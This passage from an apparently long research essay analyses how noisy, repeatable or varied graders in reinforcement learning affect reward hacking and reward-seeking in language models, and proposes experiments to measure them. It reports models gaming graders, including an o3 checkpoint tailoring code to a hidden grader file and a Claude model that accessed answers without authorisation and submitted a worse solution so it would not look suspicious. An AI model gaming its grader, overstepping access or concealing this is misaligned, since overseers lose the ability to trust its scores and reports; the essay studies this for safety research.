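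Rad and colleagues use this result to describe a whole training run. If $w$ is the share of wrong answers and $\eta$ is the learning rate, in the simplest case

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,[w(1-w)]^2$$

Everything on the right except $J$ has a fixed sign, so the sign of $J$ determines the direction of learning. When $J$ is above zero, wrong answers eventually die out and noise affects only how long that takes, which Rad and colleagues summarise as "rate, not fate". At $J = 0.5$, training needs roughly twice as many updates as without noise. When $J$ is zero, the grader passes right and wrong answers equally often, and only drift remains. When $J$ is below zero, the grader passes wrong answers more often than right ones, and training makes right answers rarer.

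To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly reversed some of the unit tests' verdicts. They ran each setting five times, with 1,410 updates per run. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of a separate set of problems on its first attempt.

| $J$ | False acceptances, $f$ | False rejections, $m$ | Solved after training | Change in points |
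|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The change of direction at zero is clear. The evidence is weaker for "rate, not fate", the claim that noise slows learning without changing where it ends up. The noisier runs were still behind when training stopped, and Rad and colleagues leave open whether they would have caught up.

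The two settings with a $J$ of 0.3 also gave different results. The formula may explain why, though the rough calculation here is not in the paper. Consider a problem that the model solves 12.8% of the time. If the grader's only errors are false rejections, 3.8% of attempts pass, so $\sigma$ is 0.19 and the advantage of right answers is about 1.56. If its only errors are false acceptances, 74% of attempts pass, which raises $\sigma$ to 0.44 and lowers the advantage to 0.68. Rad and colleagues used groups of eight, which would narrow the difference because about 73% of groups in the first case would contain no passing attempt.

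The last row shows that a grader can be noisy and still worth predicting. The grader in that row passes 60% of wrong answers and 50% of right ones, so a model with this information would score better by deliberately answering wrongly.

### Noise that changes the outcome

Developers often penalise a model for moving too far from its state before training. Rad and colleagues show that the reward and the penalty then balance at an intermediate point, which is closer to the model's starting state when $J$ is smaller. More training doesn't recover the lost improvement. Gupta and Joshi describe a study with such a penalty and a fixed amount of training, in which random errors lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 percentage points, depending on the model.

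They also report that Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when rewards were reversed on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without reward errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed, although $J$ was still 0.4. Evidently the model or the training recipe matters as well as $J$.

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* tested 25 combinations of error rates on programming tasks. With equal rates of false acceptance and false rejection, the best unit-test score during a run was 0.892 at 5%, 0.899 at 15%, 0.869 at 30%, 0.851 at 40% and 0.781 at 50%. Moderate noise hardly changed these peak scores. But each setting used a single random seed, and a peak score can be inflated by chance and doesn't show whether performance later declined.

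In October 2025 Cai and colleagues injected errors at the rates of the worked example, $f = 0.1$ and $m = 0.2$, while training small models on mathematics. They also corrected for the errors, in one method by replacing each score $r$ with

$$\hat r = \frac{r - f}{1 - f - m}$$

A pass then counts as about 1.29 and a fail as −0.14, so right answers average 1 and wrong ones 0, as they would with a perfect grader. The developer has to skip the usual division by the group's standard deviation, which would cancel the correction. Cai and colleagues report that corrected training did nearly as well as training without grader errors.

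Uncorrected noise also harmed abilities that the training did not involve. Training Llama-3.2-3B with noisy rewards lowered its accuracy on a set of school science questions from 73.9% to 43.9%, while training with clean rewards left it unchanged. The theory of $J$ concerns only right and wrong answers to the training tasks, so it does not predict this loss.

In another experiment, the grader wrongly passed 20% of bad answers in every format, but wrongly failed 5% of good answers in some formats and 45% in others. $J$ stayed positive, at 0.75 or 0.35, but Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average score on six benchmarks fell from 20.3% before training to 17.6% afterwards. Cai and colleagues show that when errors depend on features of the text, the update gains an extra term, the covariance between the errors and those features. Training can then push the model towards whichever features the grader treats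 leniently. That may not explain all of the drop, because corrections that assumed constant error rates still raised the average to more than 31%.

### Improvement from random rewards

If $J$ is zero, the score contains no information about which answers are right, and the theory predicts no improvement on average. *Spurious Rewards*, a 2025 paper by Shao and colleagues, reported an exception. As Gupta and Joshi recount, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved by 21.4 points on MATH-500 when its rewards were random, compared with 29.1 points when they were correct. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and Qwen's gain mostly disappeared on problems from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition.

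Shao and colleagues attributed the gain from random rewards to clipping, which limits how far an update can change the probability of a piece of text. Updates from random rewards should cancel out on average, but clipping can leave a net push towards what a model already tends to do. This model tended to reason in a code-like style, which helped it with mathematics.

Other researchers suspected that the model had seen the test problems before. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it completed 54.6% of them correctly, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) builds on this suspicion and proposes that random rewards switch the model from general reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

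*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) offers a third account, that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied a model's answers are. By Gupta and Joshi's summary, it also holds that the bias from clipping is too small to act as a learning signal. It found gains in models outside the Qwen family too, and attributed them to the strength of the model.

More recent experiments separate the effect of the model from the effect of its input. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two versions of a model on the same attempts with the same random rewards, and one changed more than the other. Training on random strings of text also gave sharply different results with and without a mathematics instruction. The paper concludes that random rewards can make useful behaviour more usable if the model can already produce it from the information in the prompt.

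Gupta and Joshi regard the mechanism as an open question. But all of these accounts attribute much of the effect to something the model had before training, so an uninformative grader may still change a model's habits. If a model already tended to reason about graders, random rewards might strengthen that tendency too. This is speculation, since the experiments concern mathematical ability, but it is a reason not to assume that an uninformative grader is safe.

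### Errors that a policy can trigger

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random grader errors with repeatable ones. They trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can always compute correctly, and built specific faults into the grader.

Consistent false rejections did little lasting harm. When the grader rejected correct answers containing a common piece of mathematical notation, the models first stopped using the notation and then learned to do the sums. Moderate random errors also delayed learning but did not change the final result much.

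False acceptances were more serious. One grader also passed answers that were close to correct. By about the fiftieth update it was accepting nearly every wrong answer the model gave, so the attempts in a group had almost identical scores and learning stalled. Another passed any answer that contained a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", the model began its answers with it and still did mostly sound arithmetic, but its accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% under a perfect grader. When the word was "python", the model learned to write Python-like code and invent the code's output, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%.

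The error rate at the start of training did not predict these results. An error that is very rare at first can still ruin the run, because the model learns to trigger it more often. Gupta and Joshi report that the loss of accuracy followed the trigger's starting frequency multiplied by its conditional advantage, roughly how much better attempts with the trigger scored than those without it. The model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, because its advantage was too small.

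The sample outputs that Egashira and colleagues publish contain no reasoning about a grader. A model that already says "Certainly" sometimes can learn to say it habitually, just as the CoastRunners agent learned to loop. Repeatable errors in the grader can therefore reward a model that doesn't know they exist, provided it happens to produce the trigger often enough.

### What follows for reward-seeking

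None of these experiments measured reward-seeking, so the following argument is an inference from their results and from the toy model in which a policy sometimes reasons about reward and otherwise relies on local skill.

Let $R$ be the average pass rate before any random errors. With errors, the average score becomes

$$\tilde R = f + J R$$

The constant $f$ does not affect the direction of learning, and $J$ multiplies every gradient by the same amount. In the example where the pulls on the grader habit and on local skill were about 0.002 and 0.208, a $J$ of 0.5 reduces them to 0.001 and 0.104, so local skill still grows about 105 times faster. Dividing by $\sigma$ does not change the comparison either, because all attempts at a task share the same $\sigma$. A noisy run therefore resembles a clean run that stopped earlier, and if developers train for longer to recover the lost performance,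 they also recover whatever reward-seeking the clean run would have produced.

The balance can shift if some tasks are graded more noisily than others. If random errors are concentrated on the tasks where thinking about the grader helps most, those tasks contribute less to training, and training reinforces that habit less.

Costs change the conclusion too. Suppose that reasoning about the grader raises the pass rate by $d$ and that the training program charges $c$ for the extra text. The program can measure length exactly, so random errors shrink the gain but not the charge. The net advantage is

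$$J d - c$$

With $d = 0.06$ and $c = 0.03$, this is 0.03 under a perfect grader and 0.012 when $J$ is 0.7. It is zero when $J = c/d$, which is 0.5 here, and training discourages the habit when $J$ is lower.

This depends on how thinking about the grader puts a model at a disadvantage. If it sometimes makes the model run out of space and fail the task, the model loses passes, and random grading errors shrink that loss along with the gain. The net advantage is then $J(d - c)$, which has the same sign as $d - c$ whenever $J$ is positive.

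The threshold also applies to honest effort. If checking a calculation raises the pass rate by 0.04 and adds 0.03 to the length penalty, it lowers the expected reward once $J$ falls below 0.75. Reasoning about the grader still raises the expected reward until $J$ is much lower. Noise combined with a length penalty discourages any kind of thinking whose benefit is small compared with the penalty it adds.

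Repeatable errors can favour reward-seeking because they give a model something to predict other than the quality of the work. In the earlier example, one judge passed a random 20% of wrong answers and another passed the 20% that opened with a set phrase. If neither fails a right answer, both have a $J$ of 0.8, but $d$ is larger for the second judge because a model can learn to predict its errors.

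However, a model with no idea of the grader can also pick up such a phrase, as the "Certainly" experiment shows. Prediction helps most when the trigger is rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a trigger appears by accident in one ordinary attempt in 10,000, and that a model reasons about its grader in 1% of attempts and works out the trigger in a fifth of those. A run of 138,000 attempts would contain about 14 accidental discoveries and 276 deliberate ones. The deliberate attempts would strengthen both the use of the trigger and the reasoning that found it. If the trigger already appeared in one attempt in ten, the model would learn to use it by rote long before its reasoning could make much difference.

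### Whether noisy graders protect

Noise might still offer some protection that doesn't show up in averages, because random errors obscure small advantages more than large ones. Suppose a model reasons about its grader in 1% of attempts, or about 1,380 attempts in a run of 138,000, and passes about half of its attempts. With a perfect grader, about 280 attempts with such reasoning are enough to distinguish a six-point advantage from chance at two standard errors. The number needed rises to about 1,100 at $J = 0.5$ and about 3,100 at $J = 0.3$, which is more than the 1,380 in the run. Reasoning about the grader is then in roughly the position of a gene variant whose advantage is too small for the size of its population. It may still spread by luck, but it will more often stay rare.

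The trigger that worked half the time is the best experimental support for the idea that making a loophole unreliable can stop a policy from exploiting it. How unreliable the loophole must be depends on how often honest work succeeds. A model that can solve 85% of the sums honestly would score lower by using a trick that works half the time. On a task where honest work almost always fails, the same trick would raise the score a great deal, and reasoning about the grader also helps most on such tasks.

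Random false rejections make legitimate reward harder to get, which may help cheating spread. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which a model could alter its own grader. The model's early attempts to cheat failed and it gave up, but it later tried again and succeeded, most readily when legitimate reward was hard to get.

The noise in a real grader is also seldom purely random. Gupta and Joshi report that when researchers trained a model with a weak medical judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the model had not met rose from 39% to 65% as training went on. There was no such trend with a strong judge. This is evidence about reward hacking rather than reward-seeking, but it suggests that using a cheap, error-prone judge would be a poor way to get the protection that random errors might offer.

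Developers could instead add random errors to a good grader. They would lose some learning from every task, including those done honestly, and exploiting a remaining loophole would still be worthwhile if it were valuable enough. Repairing the loophole reduces $d$ directly and preserves or improves $J$.

An experiment could settle much of this by training copies of one model on the same tasks with three different graders: an accurate one, one that makes random errors, and one with the same error rates whose errors a model could predict. Researchers could then lead each copy to believe that graders and users want different things, as Højmark and colleagues did, and see whose wishes it followed. They would have to compare the copies at equal skill as well as after equal numbers of updates. Otherwise the copy trained with random errors might look less inclined to seek reward only because it had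 learned less overall.

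## What variety among graders changes

Even a grader that makes no random errors can be hard to predict if it is one of many that reward different things. A policy trained by such a mixture has no single criterion to aim at. This could make reward-seeking less useful if the policy can't tell which grader will score a given task.

A model might train on programming exercises from two publishers, one whose grader deducts points for functions without comments and one whose grader deducts points for functions with them. The exercises never mention comments, but each publisher has its own page layout. A model that always comments, or never does, loses points on half of the exercises, while one that infers the grader from the layout and comments accordingly loses none. If the developer gives every exercise the same layout, the model can no longer make that inference, and knowing about the two graders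 doesn't help it choose whether to comment.

Many differences between graders follow from what users want. When a user asks for a summary of at most 200 words, for example, the grader counts words, and a model that only wants to do what the user asked will adapt as readily as a reward-seeker. This kind of variety favours careful reading of the request. Variety favours reward-seeking over doing what the user asked only when graders differ in ways that the request doesn't explain but other cues reveal.

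Some trained models already look for such cues. In a transcript that Højmark and colleagues publish, a hidden file in the model's environment, grader.py, checks whether code parses text in a certain way. An o3 checkpoint added that parsing to its code, although the parsing had nothing to do with the task. In evaluations aimed at reward-seeking, the two o3 checkpoints took final actions directed at the grader in 39–42% of transcripts and wrote about the grader in 30–32%. Models can also guess what a grader checks without finding a file. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's observation that early training snapshots of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a hypothetical grader probably checked and tailored their output to it.

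### How good the guess has to be

The toy model of reward-seeking gives attempts that reason about reward a single success rate, $s_r$. A small extension, which uses invented numbers and is not part of *Physics of RL*, divides that rate in two. Let $k$ be the probability that the model identifies the grader correctly. If it succeeds at a rate $s_{\text{id}}$ when it is right about the grader and $s_{\text{mis}}$ when it is wrong, then

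$$s_r = k\,s_{\text{id}} + (1-k)\,s_{\text{mis}}$$

Reasoning about the grader beats local skill, $s_l$, when

$$k > \frac{s_l - s_{\text{mis}}}{s_{\text{id}} - s_{\text{mis}}}$$

Suppose attempts succeed at a rate of 0.5 after a correct identification, 0.2 after a mistaken one, and 0.3 with local skill. The threshold is then 0.1/0.3, or one third. The table shows how the advantage changes with $k$. Its last column gives the number of tasks at which the initial pull on the habit equals the pull on each local skill. This assumes that the habit starts at 1% of attempts and transfers completely, while local skill doesn't transfer at all.

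| Chance of identifying the grader | Success when reasoning about it | Advantage over local skill | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | +20 points | 105 |
| 90% | 47% | +17 points | 124 |
| 50% | 35% | +5 points | 420 |
| 40% | 32% | +2 points | 1,050 |
| 20% | 26% | −4 points | No number is enough |

The threshold rises as the model gets better at the work. At a local skill of 40%, the model has to identify the grader two thirds of the time, and at 50% even perfect identification gives it no advantage.

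These figures assume that the model acts on every guess. A more careful model might detect when it cannot identify the grader and then work as it would have without guessing. It would pass 50% of attempts when it identified the grader and 30% otherwise, so its advantage would be $0.2k$, which is positive however small $k$ is. If the reasoning lowered the score by 0.02, the model would need to identify the grader only 10% of the time to break even. Making graders hard to identify therefore does much less to discourage targeting by a model that can detect when it is guessing.

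### Critical diversity

In *Physics of RL*, the critical diversity (the number of training environments at which reward-seeking wins) rises as the initial habit becomes rarer. If the habit transfers completely and local skill doesn't transfer at all, setting the initial pulls equal gives a rough formula for it:

$$N \approx \frac{s_l(1-s_l)}{p\,(s_r - s_l)}$$

Here $p$ is the initial frequency of reasoning about reward, so if that reasoning starts out ten times rarer, it needs ten times as many environments. The simulations roughly match this, although the formula applies only to the start of training.

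Imperfect transfer of the habit raises the number too. If only a share $\kappa$ of each gain carries over to another task, the 105 tasks of the earlier example become

$$N = 1 + \frac{104}{\kappa}$$

This is 209 when half of each gain carries over and 1,041 when a tenth does.

The post's less uniform simulation places each environment in an abstract space, where transfer falls with distance, and draws starting frequencies, skills and learning speeds at random. The number of environments ranges from one to 10,000. Reward-seeking counts as the winner once the trained model's average tendency to seek reward exceeds a set threshold.

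An environment in these simulations combines a task with a way of scoring it, so the results don't distinguish variety among tasks from variety among graders, which could have quite different effects. If a thousand repair tasks all use similar unit tests, whatever a model learns about those tests helps on every task. But a rote habit such as matching any visible test also helps on every task, and the model can acquire it without thinking about graders. Mallen and Shlegeris warn that a few narrow motives could earn nearly all the reward, and this applies most strongly when the graders are similar.

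With many graders, rote habits have less time to form. In a run of 138,000 attempts, a trick that appears by accident 1% of the time would turn up about 345 times under each of four graders, but only once or twice under each of 1,000. A model that reasons about graders can try a plausible trick the first time it encounters one, but only if graders are similar enough that experience with one helps it guess about another. The pressure towards reward-seeking should therefore be greatest when there are many graders built along similar lines, such as rubrics in a common format.

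Variety among graders removes narrow proxies, which is why developers use it. But as Højmark and colleagues noted, it doesn't separate reward-seekers from aligned models, so it can eliminate the alternatives to both and still leave either one as the result.

### When learning evolves in animals

Biologists have studied the similar problem of why animals learn some behaviours when others are innate. Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019), in *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment*, describe a consensus that the predictability and timescale of environmental change are crucial. *A case for environmental statistics of early-life effects* explains that early experience is most useful when conditions stay stable within an animal's life but vary between generations. Conditions that never change favour a genetically fixed response, while rapid change within a lifetime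 makes early information outdated.

A single attempt is the closest thing a policy has to a lifetime, in that the grader normally stays the same throughout an attempt but may differ in the next one. A test file that the model finds in its first few steps is therefore still a good guide to the grader at the end, which gives the model a reason to look for one.

David Stephens and his student Aimee Dunlap separated change into two components. One is the fixity of the best action, which is how consistently the same choice is best. The other is the reliability of experience, or how well what an animal has experienced indicates the best choice. A simplified calculation shows why it is the comparison between them that matters. Say that a fly can lay its eggs on either of two fruits, and that one fruit is the better choice in a fraction $b$ of generations. The fly's experience points to the better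 fruit with probability $q$. An inborn preference for the usual fruit is right with probability $b$ and a fly that follows its experience is right with probability $q$, so learning pays when

$$q > b$$

If a fly's experience is right 80% of the time ($q = 0.8$) and the usual fruit is better 90% of the time ($b = 0.9$), the fly does better with an inborn preference than by learning. If the usual fruit is better only 60% of the time, the fly does better by learning. The same threshold, $q > b$, applies to a fly that uses both sources of information. When experience contradicts the usual choice, it is right with a relative weight of $q(1-b)$ and wrong with a relative weight of $b(1-q)$, and the first is larger only if $q$ is greater than $b$. If learning has drawbacks of its own, $q$ must exceed $b$ by some margin.

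*Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference* (Dunlap and Stephens, 2009) reports an experiment that varied both components, how fixed the best action was and how reliable experience was, in fruit fly populations over 30 generations. Dunlap's doctoral thesis, *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory* (Dunlap-Lehtilä, 2009), reports that the interaction of the two determined when learning evolved and when non-learning did. The effect of more reliable experience depended on how fixed the best action was.

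The same comparison applies to graders if only the behaviour a grader favours will pass. Fixity is the share of tasks on which the model's default behaviour is the favoured one, and reliability is the share on which the model identifies the grader correctly. If one grader scores 90% of the tasks, a model must identify the grader correctly more than 90% of the time to do better than the default. If ten graders with different preferences share the tasks equally, the threshold falls to 10%. A model therefore has little to gain from identifying graders when a few unusual ones are added to a uniform set, but much to gain when many graders are evenly mixed, as long as the cues remain.

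Selection can also determine which cues a learner uses. In a second experiment in the thesis, Dunlap-Lehtilä varied the reliability of smells and colours separately. After 40 generations, flies from environments with reliable smells learned better about smells than about colours, and flies from environments with reliable colours did the reverse. A policy might similarly come to rely on a task's layout if layout predicted which grader would score the task and wording did not.

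Reliable cues shape what evolves, and they also help individuals learn. *The reliability of environmental cues shape learning and selection against deleterious alleles* describes experiments in which female seed beetles searched for uninfested seeds over five consecutive runs. Females with a reliable cue found the seeds faster than those with an unreliable cue or none, and they improved more between runs.

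Learning has drawbacks, and it may not help at first. *Quantifying the Adaptive Value of Learning in Foraging Behavior* (Eliassen, Jørgensen and colleagues, 2009) models animals foraging in patches and compares learning with inherited rules for when to leave a patch. Learning was most valuable in variable environments, although it was most efficient when there was little variability. In *A neural network model for the evolution of learning in changing environments*, the time spent on learning could evolve towards zero when a simulation started with random networks, because the networks could not yet benefit from it. The experimenters had to fix the number of learning episodes at 20 for the first 10,000 generations. Once they let the number evolve, learning persisted under a broad range of conditions.

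A policy with poor initial guesses about its graders has the same problem. At a 20% chance of identification, the advantage in the table is negative, so training discourages the habit before the guesses can improve. A language model may avoid this because it has already trained on text about graders when reinforcement learning begins.

The biological evidence supports the condition under which conditional behaviour has an advantage, but it doesn't show that the learner comes to care about what selects it. The flies became better at learning from smells or colours, but nothing suggests that they came to care how many descendants they had. A policy could likewise learn to leave out comments when it sees a certain layout without having any idea that a grader exists. With only two layouts, it would probably learn nothing more than that. Dunlap and colleagues also warn that theorists mean markedly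 different things by "change", which is a reason not to apply numerical thresholds from one field to the other.

### When no cue identifies the grader

Variation among graders still exerts selection when a policy cannot detect it, but it favours different behaviour. *Environmental predictability drives different routes to adaptation* compared fruit flies under temperatures that varied predictably with fruit flies under temperatures that varied at random. Predictable variation favoured better survival in the heat, while random variation favoured changes in reproduction. A policy that cannot tell its graders apart does best with whatever behaviour passes most often across all of them.

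Variety among graders may favour honest work. Suppose a developer assigns each task at random to one of ten graders, all of which pass good work, and honest attempts produce good work half of the time. A trick that fools only one grader passes 10% of the time, so training favours honest work, which passes 50% of the time. But if the model could recognise that grader, it could use the trick there, work honestly elsewhere and pass 55% of the time. Hiding the graders' identity prevents this.

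A trick that fools six of the ten graders passes 60% of the time, so training favours it. Hidden variety among the graders doesn't protect against a flaw that most of them share. Improving honest work helps, because once honest attempts succeed 70% of the time, they pass more often than the trick does on its own.

A reward-seeker can still reason about what most graders would pass. But if the same behavior passes on every task, a model can also learn it as an ordinary habit, without reasoning about graders. Hidden variety among graders should therefore weaken reward-seeking more than it weakens reward hacking. The exception is a flaw that the graders share and that ordinary attempts almost never trigger by accident, since only a model that reasons about graders may find it.

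### Several judges on one attempt

Developers can also have several graders, called an ensemble, score the same attempt and then combine the scores. This works well when the graders' errors are independent. If five judges each pass a random 20% of wrong answers, a majority passes only about 6%. But if all five pass every answer that opens with a particular phrase, the majority does too. Real judges fall between these cases. Gupta and Joshi found that the verdicts of nine judging models were worth about two independent votes, which is much closer to the second case.

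In an early test of the idea, *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) used ensembles of reward models both to train a policy and to choose the best of several finished answers. Adapting an answer to one reward model did not improve its score under another trained on the same data. The preference data did not settle much of what makes an answer good, and each model filled those gaps differently.

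Ensembles reduced this problem, and they worked better when their members differed more. Each training run has a seed, a number that sets its random choices. Reward models given different seeds starting in pretraining (the long first stage, in which a network learns from general text) made a better ensemble than models that differed only in the seeds of their final training. Both kinds of ensemble outperformed single reward models. But Eisenstein and colleagues found several forms of reward hacking that neither kind prevented, because all the models in an ensemble made similar errors.

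*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports the same difficulty with language models as evaluators. It trains a model without an answer key, using evaluators' judgements as the reward. When the model evaluated itself, it eventually learned to exploit its own weaknesses as a judge. With an ensemble of evaluators, the reward rose more smoothly, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, improved at first. With further training, the ensemble's reward kept rising while true accuracy fell, apparently because the model had found strategies that worked on all the evaluators.

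Both experiments concern reward hacking, which a model can do without any concept of a grader, so they don't show whether ensembles make a model more or less likely to reason about who is judging it.

Ensembles may do little against such reasoning, because an ensemble that scores every task is, for the policy, a single grader. It makes fewer random errors than its members, which by itself makes its scores easier to predict, and its remaining errors are the ones its members share. An ensemble can therefore close many small loopholes and still give the policy a consistent grader to target. It reduces reward-seeking only if those loopholes were the policy's main reason for thinking about the grader.

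A capable model may also try to satisfy two kinds of check at once. Højmark and colleagues describe a case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos. The model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks." The possibility of a second reviewer changed how the model used the answers but did not stop it from using them. This single episode doesn't show how often models behave this way.

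### Rubrics and graders that change during training

Another way to add variety is to write a new rubric each time a task comes up. Gerek and colleagues' measurements suggest that this would change scores noticeably. Most of a task's rubrics would probably include its main requirements, but an incidental criterion might appear in only a few. Over many updates, training would therefore reinforce behaviour that meets the main requirements much more consistently than behaviour that meets an incidental criterion.

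If the developer grades all sixteen attempts in a group with the same rubric, the update can still reinforce that rubric's incidental criteria, and these effects average out only when the task comes up again with other rubrics. If each attempt gets a different rubric, some attempts will score higher than others merely because their rubric was easier, which adds noise to the comparison within the group.

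New rubrics cannot correct errors that every rubric judge misses. A judge that only reads code might overlook the malformed line in the Astropy patch under any set of criteria. Changing the method, for example by running the program, would then help more than any number of new rubrics. It would also reduce the flaws that all graders share, which hidden variation protects against least.

Developers sometimes revise a grader after discovering that a policy is exploiting it. A reward-seeker that notices the revision can adapt at once, whereas a rote habit weakens only over further updates. Frequent revisions could therefore give a lasting advantage to models that look for signs of what the current grader rewards. However, if a revision leaves no trace in the task or its surroundings, the reward-seeker continues to aim at the old grader until training changes its expectations.

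Animals face a version of this when conditions change quickly within their lifetimes. *A case for environmental statistics of early-life effects* notes that recent cues should then often count for more than older ones, which favours learning that can revise earlier estimates rather than irreversible commitments. The corresponding strategy for a policy would be to give evidence about the grader from the current task more weight than what it learned from earlier tasks.

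Revising graders may also teach a model about graders without changing its aims. Højmark and colleagues raise this possibility for training against misaligned behaviour. A reward-seeker that loses reward for some action may conclude only that graders penalise the action in that setting, and may behave much the same elsewhere. As preliminary support, they cite an earlier finding by Schoen and colleagues that alignment training generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders. That finding concerns awareness, so it doesn't establish that the less successful runs involved reward-seeking.

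### An experiment on grader variety

To separate these effects, one would have to vary the graders and measure reward-seeking and reward hacking in the same models. Researchers could start with copies of one language model that reason about graders in a known, small share of attempts, and train all of them on the same programming tasks. Only the grading would differ:

| Condition | Graders | Cue to the grader |
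|---|---|---|
| Uniform | One grader with one harmless preference, such as a naming style | Not needed |
| Inferable | Many graders with different preferences | Each has a recognisable task layout |
| Hidden | The same graders, assigned at random | None |
| Shared flaw | The hidden graders, all of which also accept one kind of faulty program | None |

The graders' preferences should be unrelated to the user's request, because an aligned model would also adapt to preferences that were related to it. They should also be worth the same number of points in every condition. Separate runs of the inferable condition with 4, 16, 64 and 256 graders could show whether a few graders produce rote rules and a larger number produces something more general.

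To measure reward hacking, researchers could run every program against a complete set of tests not used in training, and count the faulty programs that the training graders had accepted. To measure reward-seeking, they could use the method of Højmark and colleagues, with documents about a style that no grader had rewarded in training. A model with a separate rule for each layout would have no rule for the new style, so the documents should have little effect on its behaviour. A model that had learned to find out what graders reward should follow the preference that the documents attribute to the grader.

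If the analysis of variety is right, the gap in the grader's favour should be largest in the inferable condition and grow with the number of graders. The shared flaw should increase the number of faulty programs without increasing the gap much, as long as ordinary attempts trigger the flaw fairly often. If the gap were equally large under inferable and hidden graders, the ability to identify a grader would matter less than the toy model implies, and reward-seeking would have to come from something else in the training.

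A small version of the experiment could be modest in scale compared with the o3 study, which used 36 copies of each checkpoint. With one style, one rival authority and three training runs per condition, the four conditions would need 24 copies for the documents. The runs should be repeated because, with only one per condition, the researchers could not separate the effect of the graders from chance differences in which habits appeared early. They should also compare the models at equal skill on the complete tests, since the threshold for identifying a grader rises as local skill improves.
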